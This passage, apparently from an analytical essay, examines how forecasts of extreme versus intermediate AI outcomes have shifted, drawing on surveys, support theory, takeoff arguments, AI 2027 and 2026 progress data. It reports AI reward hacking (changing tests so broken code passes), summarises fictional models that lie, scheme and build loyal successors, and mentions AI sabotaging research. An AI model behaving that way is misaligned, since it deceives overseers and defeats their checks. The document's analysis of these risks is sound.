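| AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
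| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Other | 4% | 1% |

The people most worried about extinction were also the most hopeful. In futures where powerful AI is widely used, they gave most of their probability to very happy lives or extinction and much less to anything in between. The sceptics gave almost nothing to extinction and thought middling lives nearly twice as likely as very happy ones. They also gave about a fifth of their probability to a future where powerful AI exists but society hardly uses it, perhaps because it costs too much or people decide against it.

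In interviews and written comments, sceptics described several futures other than utopia or extinction. AI might remain a tool like the internet, people might gradually merge with it, or civilisation might collapse and then recover.

A score between 4 and 8 includes a world about as happy as today's, since the median country scored 5.68 in 2020–22. The scale can't identify futures in which people are comfortable but powerless, because contented people under permanent AI control could score above 8.

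The study's main question about catastrophe leaves out such futures too. It counts only extinction or an extreme, lasting collapse, in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. The researchers explained that they had wanted to include permanent dystopias but couldn't find a satisfactory definition. Forecasters need a question that somebody can eventually settle, and it is much easier to settle whether most humans are dead than whether humanity has lost its potential.

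The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The question covered extinction and two less extreme outcomes from AI, the loss of more than half the population and well-being below 4. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen and the sceptics gave 30%, though they disagreed about when.

| When the first of these happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
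|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

Sceptics who expect the world to muddle through until 2100 don't necessarily expect it to do so forever. They thought disaster was more likely after 2200 than in the rest of this century, although the later period is about ten times as long. The worried group expected the danger to pass if people survived the arrival of powerful AI. Both groups were asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

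The agreement is easy to exaggerate. "At least one bad outcome" includes both human extinction and a century of misery that people later escape, and "never" includes both utopia and a thousand years of mediocrity. Each group also had only 11 people, so one or two different participants could have changed the medians noticeably.

### Two people's numbers

Individuals who publish a full breakdown avoid the problem of combining medians. In April 2023, Christiano gave these estimates:

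- **AI takeover, 22%.** This consists of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for smarter AI that those systems build later.
- **Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, 20%.** This consists of 11% for deaths in an AI takeover and 9% for other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of such AI, 46%.** This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

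Any of the three totals could be called his p(doom), and the largest is more than twice the smallest. If the future goes irreversibly wrong in 46% of cases and most people die in 20%, then most people survive into a permanently damaged future in the other 26%, an estimate he did not state himself. That 26% includes half of his takeover scenarios. He warned readers not to take the figures too precisely, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

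In June 2026, Alexander gave a 20% chance that AIs would want humanity gone and, if they did not, a 30% chance that something else would curtail humanity's future. His forecast therefore comes to about a 24% chance of a future curtailed in some other way (30% of the remaining 80%) and a 56% chance of neither outcome.

The two forecasts look very similar. Christiano and Alexander each gave about a quarter of their probability to a damaged future of some other kind, and a little over half to none of these disasters. But their categories don't match exactly, because Christiano counted deaths while Alexander started from the AIs' goals. Neither divided the disaster-free share into superb and merely decent futures, so either could have concentrated it on superb futures or spread it across intermediate ones.

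One breakdown can't show whether someone's views have changed, and Christiano's may be out of date. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a survey question's wording can shift forecasts more than years of news do. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave the same chance by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses this 69-year gap as an example of how strongly framing affects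 expert surveys.

Forecasts of extinction are at least as fragile. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower answers came from people who had first seen examples of the odds of very unlikely events. AI researchers also gave inconsistent answers, though they may be less easily swayed because they use probabilities at work. Their median was 5% for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, but 10% when another version of the question specified that the cause was human inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

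The July 2025 copy of Metaculus's five-worlds question gives Paperclipalypse 16.5%. Three months later, the site's forecast on will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) was 2%. The deadlines and the forecasters differ, and AI could kill people more than five years after AGI arrives. Still, someone could cite Metaculus as evidence that forecasters were frightened or that they were calm.

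Lists of outcomes have an effect of their own. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed "support theory", which says that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some support *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A*, when *B* is the alternative, is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

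When people judge the named parts of a category separately, their estimates usually add up to more than an estimate for the whole, because naming the parts brings more evidence to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked one group of students how likely a random death in the United States was to be from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

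The same thing may happen when people forecast the results of AI. Suppose that in someone's mind extinction has a support of 1 and "anything else" has 5. The person then gives extinction a probability of 1/6, or about 17%. If a survey replaces "anything else" with utopia, modest progress, stagnation and dictatorship, their combined support might rise to 10, which would lower the probability of extinction to 1/11, or about 9%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

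Grace and colleagues' survey shows a gap of about this size. When researchers divided 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. When one group of them estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment by itself, the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The questions were also worded differently, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The median was 5% both times, which suggests that the format mainly affected people with higher estimates.

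People who are unsure may also divide their probability evenly among the options they are given. Three of the five worlds are intermediate, so an even split would give them 60%, and the Metaculus forecasters gave them 63.6%. The 2020 survey of safety researchers had six options, so an even split would give each 16.7%, and the mean for each named scenario was between 15% and 18%. That match may be a coincidence, since nearly all of the researchers dismissed at least one scenario, which means most did not split their answers evenly. But the Metaculus forecasters would probably have produced a more bimodal forecast if four of the five worlds had been extreme and only one intermediate.

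Since 2016, researchers have named and described in detail gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups, lock-in and other futures that once came under "anything else". If support theory is right, those descriptions would have raised people's estimates for such futures even without any new evidence about AI, which makes the shift harder to measure. The higher estimates could still be justified, because people may have neglected real possibilities until somebody described them.

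## What caused the shift?

Before 2020, arguments about takeoff probably did the most to move AI safety researchers away from the classic story. After that, language models and new recruits mattered more. Methods of planning for the future and the need to persuade governments have also changed which scenarios people publish, though perhaps not which ones they believe.

The shift began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hanson had argued against a single dominant AI in 2008, Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, and 69% of the safety researchers who answered the August 2020 survey said they had already lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" story. These dates don't fit the common account that a few philosophers worried about superintelligence and then large language models changed everything. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events in the field's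 history, starts from that account. GPT-3, an earlier language model, came out a couple of months before the survey, so it may have influenced a few answers, but not the essays from 2018 and 2019.

### Arguments that had been around for years

The best support for this explanation is that several researchers said they became more optimistic as they came to expect gradual progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests comparing Yudkowsky's 2008 account of self-improving AI with *What failure looks like* to see why people claim that views on AI risk have totally changed.

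That essay also distinguishes a discontinuity, which is a switch to a new kind of growth, from speed. Growth that keeps accelerating can become explosive without a discontinuity, so someone persuaded by the arguments against one could still expect a very fast takeoff and its consequences.

Hanson had made many of the same points ten years before Christiano, so arguments alone can't explain the timing. Christiano may have had more influence because he worked on alignment himself, while Hanson doubted the whole picture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. In such a community, a criticism could spread much faster when a respected insider makes it. This explanation fits the dates, but it is a guess.

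People may also have started writing about different scenarios without changing their forecasts. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* had the impression that many people who worked on sudden jumps thought a jump was less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. For example, someone who thought a jump was 20% likely in 2014 could have started writing about gradual scenarios in 2019 without changing that estimate.

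### What AI systems turned out to be like

The early theorists had no general-purpose AI to study. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, says that Yudkowsky's work at the Singularity Institute, which he founded in 2000, moved the subject towards decision theory and mathematics. Language models later let people compare the theory with real systems.

AI systems have very uneven abilities, which seems to count against the picture of one system overtaking people at everything. However, AI that is superhuman at mathematics would be compatible with the views of both Ngo and Yudkowsky in their 2021 dialogue, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Ngo said he expected superhuman theorem-provers and programmers, and thought Yudkowsky didn't. Yudkowsky answered that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He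 did not extend this to AI that could design nanomachinery for protein-built factories to make, which he considered a different order of problem.

Companies have also improved their AI in small steps, and several have stayed close to one another in capability. This looks more like the gradual takeoff Christiano expected than a single project racing ahead. However, Yudkowsky expected the jump to come once AI could improve itself, so years of steady progress beforehand are only weak evidence against him. For example, someone might give even odds to a gradual takeoff and a late jump, and think close competition between companies was 90% likely before a gradual takeoff and 60% likely before a jump. Seeing that competition should raise their probability of a gradual takeoff from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

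Evidence about values is a more serious problem for the classic argument. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander writes that people used to fear they could never teach an AI the full complexity of human values, but language models already seem to have learned what those values are. Developers can use this by having AI grade a model's answers during training. He also cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. He infers that goodness, as humans understand it, may be something like a single direction inside the model, so that training that shifts some of the model's moral behavior shifts the rest too.

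If AI models learn the ingredients of human value as a package, Yudkowsky's fear that an AI might get almost all of them right and omit one is less plausible. But if models tend to be either good overall or bad overall, the evidence shifts probability from the worst outcomes to the best without making intermediate ones more likely.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei gives a related reason for doubting the old theory. He thinks it rests on an unstated assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his view, models instead inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. An AI like that is less likely to turn the solar system into a calculating device, but it could have the persona of a conqueror, and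 it wouldn't necessarily be gentle if it took over. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, argued that AIs too weak to count as superintelligent would be more likely to cause extinction than stronger ones with the same values, because they couldn't be as careful.

An AI can also understand what people value without acting on it. Alexander notes that many current AIs already cheat, or "reward-hack", by exploiting flaws in the grading to earn high marks. For example, a model told to repair a program may change the tests so that the broken program passes. Better understanding of what graders want could make such cheating more convincing and harder to catch. Reward hacking supports Christiano's gradual scenarios at least as much as the classic scenario, because he warned in 2019 that training would favour whatever people could measure.

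People who have seen the same models still disagree about whether they justify optimism or pessimism. Alexander says most alignment specialists are pessimistic, while most ordinary AI experts are optimistic. He is more hopeful than most people who think about AI safety, but says this is probably because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

Some of his hope comes from what people are doing rather than from the models themselves. He puts the chance of AIs that want to eliminate humanity at 20% with companies' current efforts, but would put it at 50% if they took only the precautions that ordinary business encourages. A forecast can therefore improve partly because people responded to an earlier, more pessimistic one.

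### New recruits or new opinions?

A field's average forecast can change even if nobody in it changes their mind, because new members may arrive with different views. Let *v*₀ and *v*₁ be the veterans' average estimate before and after, *n* the newcomers' average, and *s* the newcomers' share of the field. Then

change in the average = (*v*₁ − *v*₀) + *s*(*n* − *v*₁)

Surveys that report only the field's average can't show how much of a shift came from people changing their minds and how much came from new people joining. In a hypothetical field, 100 veterans give intermediate outcomes an average probability of 20%. Ten years later they give 30%, and 400 newcomers give 50%. The field's average has risen by 26 percentage points, from 20% to 46%. Ten of those points come from veterans who changed their minds, and 16 come from the newcomers.

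AI safety has grown and diversified. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) describes a first wave from about 2005 to 2013, when people at the Future of Humanity Institute and on LessWrong worked out the main ideas. In the second wave, Open Philanthropy became a major funder and new organisations such as OpenAI appeared. The third wave brought ChatGPT, safety summits and government institutes. Ngo expects more people to join as AI gets stronger, first researchers and then officials.

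The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably made it easier for machine-learning researchers to start working on AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how the earlier paper turned philosophers' worries into five technical problems. These include preventing a system from causing damage while pursuing its goal, and keeping it reliable in conditions it never met in training. Researchers can work on either of these without having any opinion about superintelligence.

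In *A genealogy of AI safety*, the share of recorded events about foundations and strategy falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Over the same period, government bodies' share of the activity rises from zero to 24%, and industry's reaches 26%. However, the 67% figure is based on only nine events, and the dataset covers recent events much more thoroughly.

Most of this influx came too late to explain the change by 2020, but governance specialists had begun to arrive earlier. The dataset's author emphasises that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. That comparison leaves out 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Adamczewski also wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* in 2019, while working in a governance programme. A commenter on the piece suggested that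 some people had always worried mainly about humans misusing AI, and were now "inside the fence more than before".

Recruitment can't be the whole explanation, since most respondents to the 2020 survey reported a change in their own estimates. Christiano and Critch, who wrote some of the best-known gradual scenarios, were already well established in the field. Newcomers may also adopt a community's existing views. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and goes on to build language models at a technology company. That student would take the classic argument into industry without bringing a new one to AI safety.

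*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes the same study as a warning about an intellectual monoculture. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that the field built its own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. If that is right, newcomers had less influence than would be expected from their numbers.

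*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety also broadened from alignment into technical governance and the safety of whole systems in response to outside critics, who thought it neglected AI's effects on society. Some insiders now make similar points. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and one of Kulveit's coauthors, argued that alignment alone wouldn't solve the problem. He said that keeping a human involved in decisions will become very expensive, and that companies will tend to spend too little on safety because they share the benefit with everyone else.

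### Scenarios for planners

People who plan for uncertain futures often want a varied set of scenarios, regardless of how likely each one is. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built *The future of AI* mainly around two questions: whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete. It wrote five scenarios with two endings each, and chose them partly for their diversity, so that officials could test a policy against very different conditions.

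In one ending, progress stalls, investors lose money, and by 2029 AI is a cheap and familiar tool. In another, misaligned AIs with conflicting goals agree to build a single successor. The successor spares a part of the Earth about the size of North America, where people live in comfort but can't leave. Their population falls to 220 million by 2196.

A list like this draws attention to intermediate futures but doesn't make them more probable. If eight out of ten endings were intermediate, that wouldn't mean CFG gave such futures an 80% probability. Several of the endings also stop between 2029 and 2032, when a world on its way to extinction or utopia could still look fairly ordinary.

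Safety researchers have their own reason to focus on particular scenarios. Garfinkel (2023), in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, compared possible situations to a shipwreck, a bowling lane with bumpers and a tightrope. Catastrophe is unavoidable in the shipwreck and impossible in the bowling lane, while on the tightrope it depends on what people do. He advised people who work on reducing these risks to plan mostly as if they were on the tightrope. By that advice, someone who gives the shipwreck 30%, the bowling lane 50% and the tightrope 20% should spend nearly all their time on the tightrope, so their published work would be a very poor guide to what they expect. The tightrope scenario can also end very well or very badly, so more work on it doesn't show that people expect an intermediate outcome.

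Moderate scenarios may also be easier to present to governments. Amodei complains that some people who warned about AI put others off by sounding religious or like science fiction, and that they demanded drastic measures the evidence didn't support. In a reply, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and that he blames the backlash against safety efforts on people who were too pessimistic. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he also has commercial reasons to prefer a calmer tone, but he may still be right about what persuades officials.

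Alexander has been unusually open about this kind of pressure. He settled on a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a pause a 40% chance but has kept his estimate at 20% rather than lowering it to 12%, mainly because a pause might only delay a disaster and is more likely in worlds that are already safer. He admitted he might also be attached to a number that "doesn't sound too high or too low".

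Still, it isn't clear that sounding moderate wins more influence with policymakers. Ahmed and colleagues report that talk of existential risk led policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to seek the community's advice. The most influential gradual scenarios also came before this official interest and were written for other researchers. The wish to sound reasonable may have affected how people have talked since 2023, but it's a poor explanation for what Christiano wrote in 2019.

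### One dissenter's reasons

Lovre's essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* gives several reasons. Lovre expects a much more gradual build-up to any AI that could permanently disempower humanity, with weaker AIs changing the world, and probably making it more resilient, before any AI can develop useful nanotechnology. Lovre also thinks that AI can be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at other things, and that people will find it easier to trade with AIs than others suppose.

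Lovre's remaining reason, which bears most directly on the final outcome, is that alignment may be relatively easy but humanity probably won't use it for anything as ambitious as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Easy alignment makes the worst outcomes less likely, and modest ambitions make the best ones less likely. Together they make intermediate outcomes more likely, whereas most of the other causes mainly affect the route or move probability from one extreme to the other.

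Trade could also leave people with a share of the future, though not everything they wanted, if AIs gain more by bargaining with people than by fighting them. Lovre therefore wants people to take AI welfare much more seriously, partly to signal to future AIs that humans want to cooperate.

The essay is less useful for dating the shift, because Lovre doesn't claim to have once held the bimodal view and doesn't single out any particular thinker. Lovre criticizes the "memetic residue" of the LessWrong community's ideas, meaning the simplified version that circulates.

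### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation makes a different prediction about who changed, when, and in what setting.

| Main cause | What we should find |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Veterans who read the criticisms of fast takeoff changed their forecasts soon afterwards, and similar people who hadn't read them did not |
| Evidence from AI | Forecasts moved after the release of particular models, even among people who had ignored the essays |
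| New people | The average moved while each veteran's forecast stayed about the same |
| Planning methods | People who write varied scenarios still give most of their probability to the extremes when someone asks for it |
| Pressure to sound reasonable | People give more moderate answers in public than in anonymous surveys |

Asking the 2020 respondents the same questions again would be a good start, because it would remove the effect of recruitment. Interviews about when and why people changed their minds would help separate the influence of arguments from that of evidence. These could be similar to the ones in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what they expected and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding as far as possible instead of deferring to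 others.

They would also show how many of the changes were independent. About 50 people in the 2020 survey said they had lowered their estimate for the classic story. If each had independently found a flaw in the story, that would be strong evidence against it. If most had trusted Christiano, their answers would add little to his judgement.

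## Why do some researchers still expect only extreme outcomes?

Some researchers still expect only extreme outcomes because they think no intermediate outcome can last once people can build superintelligence. They expect people either to lose control of it and die, or to keep control of it and gain almost everything. They think competing AIs, gradual disempowerment and decades of muddling through may come first, but only as stages on the way to either extreme.

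### One condition and one try

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. They keep the outline of the classic argument but start from how companies now train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well. They don't write its goals, and nobody can work out what those goals are by looking at the numbers.

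Good performance in training doesn't guarantee what a system will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Humans came to like sweetness, then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An AI trained to satisfy people might similarly come to pursue a goal that coincides with satisfying them only while the AI is weak. The comparison is limited because developers can examine a model's behaviour and retrain it, which evolution could not do.

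Yudkowsky and Soares answer that retraining no longer helps once a system is strong enough to kill its developers. Developers can practise on weak systems, but their method has to work the first time they use it on one that strong. A space probe poses a similar problem, because engineers can test every part on the ground but can't repair the probe after launch. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the small failures that Garfinkel hoped people would learn from are poor preparation for controlling a system that could kill them.

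In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how likely extinction is, because governments could stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They want an international ban, with monitoring of large collections of AI chips. A world under that ban would be an intermediate outcome. People would be alive and free to run their own affairs, but they would not have the benefits of superintelligence, and someone could still build one that caused extinction. The ban would have to hold every year, because a single failure could lead to extinction.

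### Two endings, written in order

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent story with two extreme endings. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming early in 2027 and then most of its research. By the autumn, its best model is secretly working towards its own goals. Researchers catch it lying, and the news leaks. A committee then has to decide whether to carry on, with a Chinese rival only a few months behind.

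In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Its AI designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser to the government. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a single system that serves them both, while the two governments believe they have signed a peace treaty. For a while people live extremely well, with cures for most diseases and generous incomes for those who don't work. In mid-2030 the AI decides that humans are in the way of its factories and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

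In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside experts and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. This produces a superintelligence that obeys its owners, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028, and people later settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee might hand its power to Congress and eventually the public, or might keep it, probably forever.

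Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the team's later work, summarise the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is harsher than the scenario, which leaves the committee's choice open. But even in the hopeful branch, there is a period when a few people could take over the world. China's misaligned AI also bargains for a share of the resources in space, so humans don't win completely.

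Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the extinction ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then added the other to show a more hopeful possibility, so the two endings don't amount to a forecast that only two outcomes are possible. They say the hopeful ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. When they published the scenario, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their medians were later.

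*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives the astonishing new technology only to the AIs, and argues that if people had it too, an engineered plague would be far from certain to kill them. This objection is good against the scenario's last step but weaker against the earlier ones, in which people hand their defences to AIs that have already turned against them. It therefore depends on whether some capable AI stays loyal.

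### What would have to go right

Sceptics can dismiss any story of AI destroying humanity as speculation. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They describe four main ways and argue that each faces a serious difficulty.

| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI | Progress has been fast, and enormous money and talent are going into it |
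| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would lead to such AI | The whole world has to agree, though each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people | AIs and people compete for resources, and people plan to control the AIs |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | The more powerful the AI, the more reliable the safeguards must be |

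Humanity is lost only if all four fail. If *s*₁ is the chance that the first story comes true, and each later *s* is the chance that the next one does when those before it have failed, then

p(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄)

If each story has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 6%. Getting it below 1% would require giving each story at least a 68% chance. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that ruling out a significant risk takes unreasonable confidence.

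The layers may also fail together. If alignment and oversight each fail 10% of the time in an easy world and 90% of the time in a hard one, and the two worlds are equally likely, then each layer has a 50% chance of failing overall. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail in 25% of cases. Here both fail in 1% of easy worlds and 81% of hard ones, for an average of 41%.

All this supports a substantial chance of disaster, one of the two peaks, but has little bearing on the other. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving even if AIs hold political power, provided people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives. By that definition, many futures in which people are comfortable but powerless, which other writers call existential catastrophes, would be survival stories.

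Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue more directly against intermediate outcomes in their replies to critics. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh had suggested that humanity might survive with permanently low welfare. They answered that if competition for resources led AIs to push people down to subsistence, it would probably lead them to push people below it too, and so to extinction. This is persuasive about AIs that pursue nothing except resources. AIs could stop short of that if they slightly preferred to have living humans around, or if their rivals enforced a law that protected people.

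### A middling world as a period

The instability argument depends less on what AIs want. Each year, something might end a middling world. A treaty could collapse, one power could defeat the others, or people could solve alignment and build a superb world. If the yearly chance of leaving the middling state is a constant *h*, the chance of still being in it after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of leaving | Still there after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
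|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

Extinction is irreversible, and a flourishing civilisation spread across many stars might be almost as permanent. If so, intermediate outcomes would become less likely over time, and the two extremes more likely.

A ban on more capable AI would be hard to make permanent. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred proposed using public anger about automation to achieve one. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they knew of no good historical example of fear of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and that such fear had usually only delayed it. The closest example they found was New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Every country in an AI ban would also have a reason to leave, because a country outside it could expect to grow faster than the rest.

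But a world that leaves one intermediate state can enter another. Suppose that each year it has a 1.5% chance of moving to an extreme and a 0.5% chance of moving to a flawed but permanent arrangement, such as an oligarchy. The chance of leaving the original state is still 2% a year, so that state is just as short-lived. A quarter of such worlds eventually end up in the flawed arrangement, though, because 0.5% is a quarter of 2%.

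The yearly chance that a middling world ends may also fall, as in MacAskill's "escape velocity", where a regime uses each secure period to make the next one safer. If the chance starts at 2% and halves every twenty years, a middling world has about a 55% chance of lasting forever. The yearly chance could equally rise, for instance if more and more people became able to build a dangerous AI at home.

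Uncertainty about the rate makes a middling world more likely to last than the average rate would imply. Take someone who gives even odds to a yearly chance of 2% and one of 0.05%. Averaging the survival chances in the last column gives a middling world about a 30% chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is the true one. Averaging the rates instead is a mistake, because it gives about 1% a year, and hardly any middling world would last a thousand years at that rate.

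Nobody has measured any of these rates. The argument is strong against people who expect comfort to continue only because it has so far, but much weaker against those who can name something that would keep an intermediate outcome stable.

### Faster progress in 2026

Faster AI progress would probably raise the yearly chance of leaving an intermediate scenario, at least at first. Several signs of faster progress appeared in 2026, and they relate to different parts of the argument.

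The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts repeatedly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

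The change in November was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This means a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%.

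In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers the less dramatic explanation that Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain as OpenAI, only later. On an index that combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. If the cause was the same, Anthropic's faster pace would be just as real, but there would be less reason to expect AI to keep accelerating its own development.

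METR's estimate and the new dates are evidence about the speed of AI development. Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align such a researcher. Alignment matters far more than speed for the risk of takeover, but an estimate of Anthropic's pace can't support their claim about it. Someone who thought alignment was 80% likely to succeed could accept every date in the update and expect the good result sooner.

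A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models do this. It uses a measure called loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The typical probability given to the correct text therefore used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

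This too may partly be catching up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and had plenty of spare computing power. Broader capability indices also show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

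Loss reveals even less than the forecast dates do about how AI will turn out. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies teach models to solve problems and to be honest and harmless. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different goals. Loss data may still affect what happens, since Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

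OpenAI has also measured how much of its own research AI can do. In September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A follow-up from OpenAI in November estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

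| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The improvement in seven months is striking. In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe research abilities as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks. The company also says humans are still central to AI development, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. This is again evidence about speed, but it has some bearing on takeover, because people who no longer do the research will find it harder to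 notice when an AI is sabotaging it.

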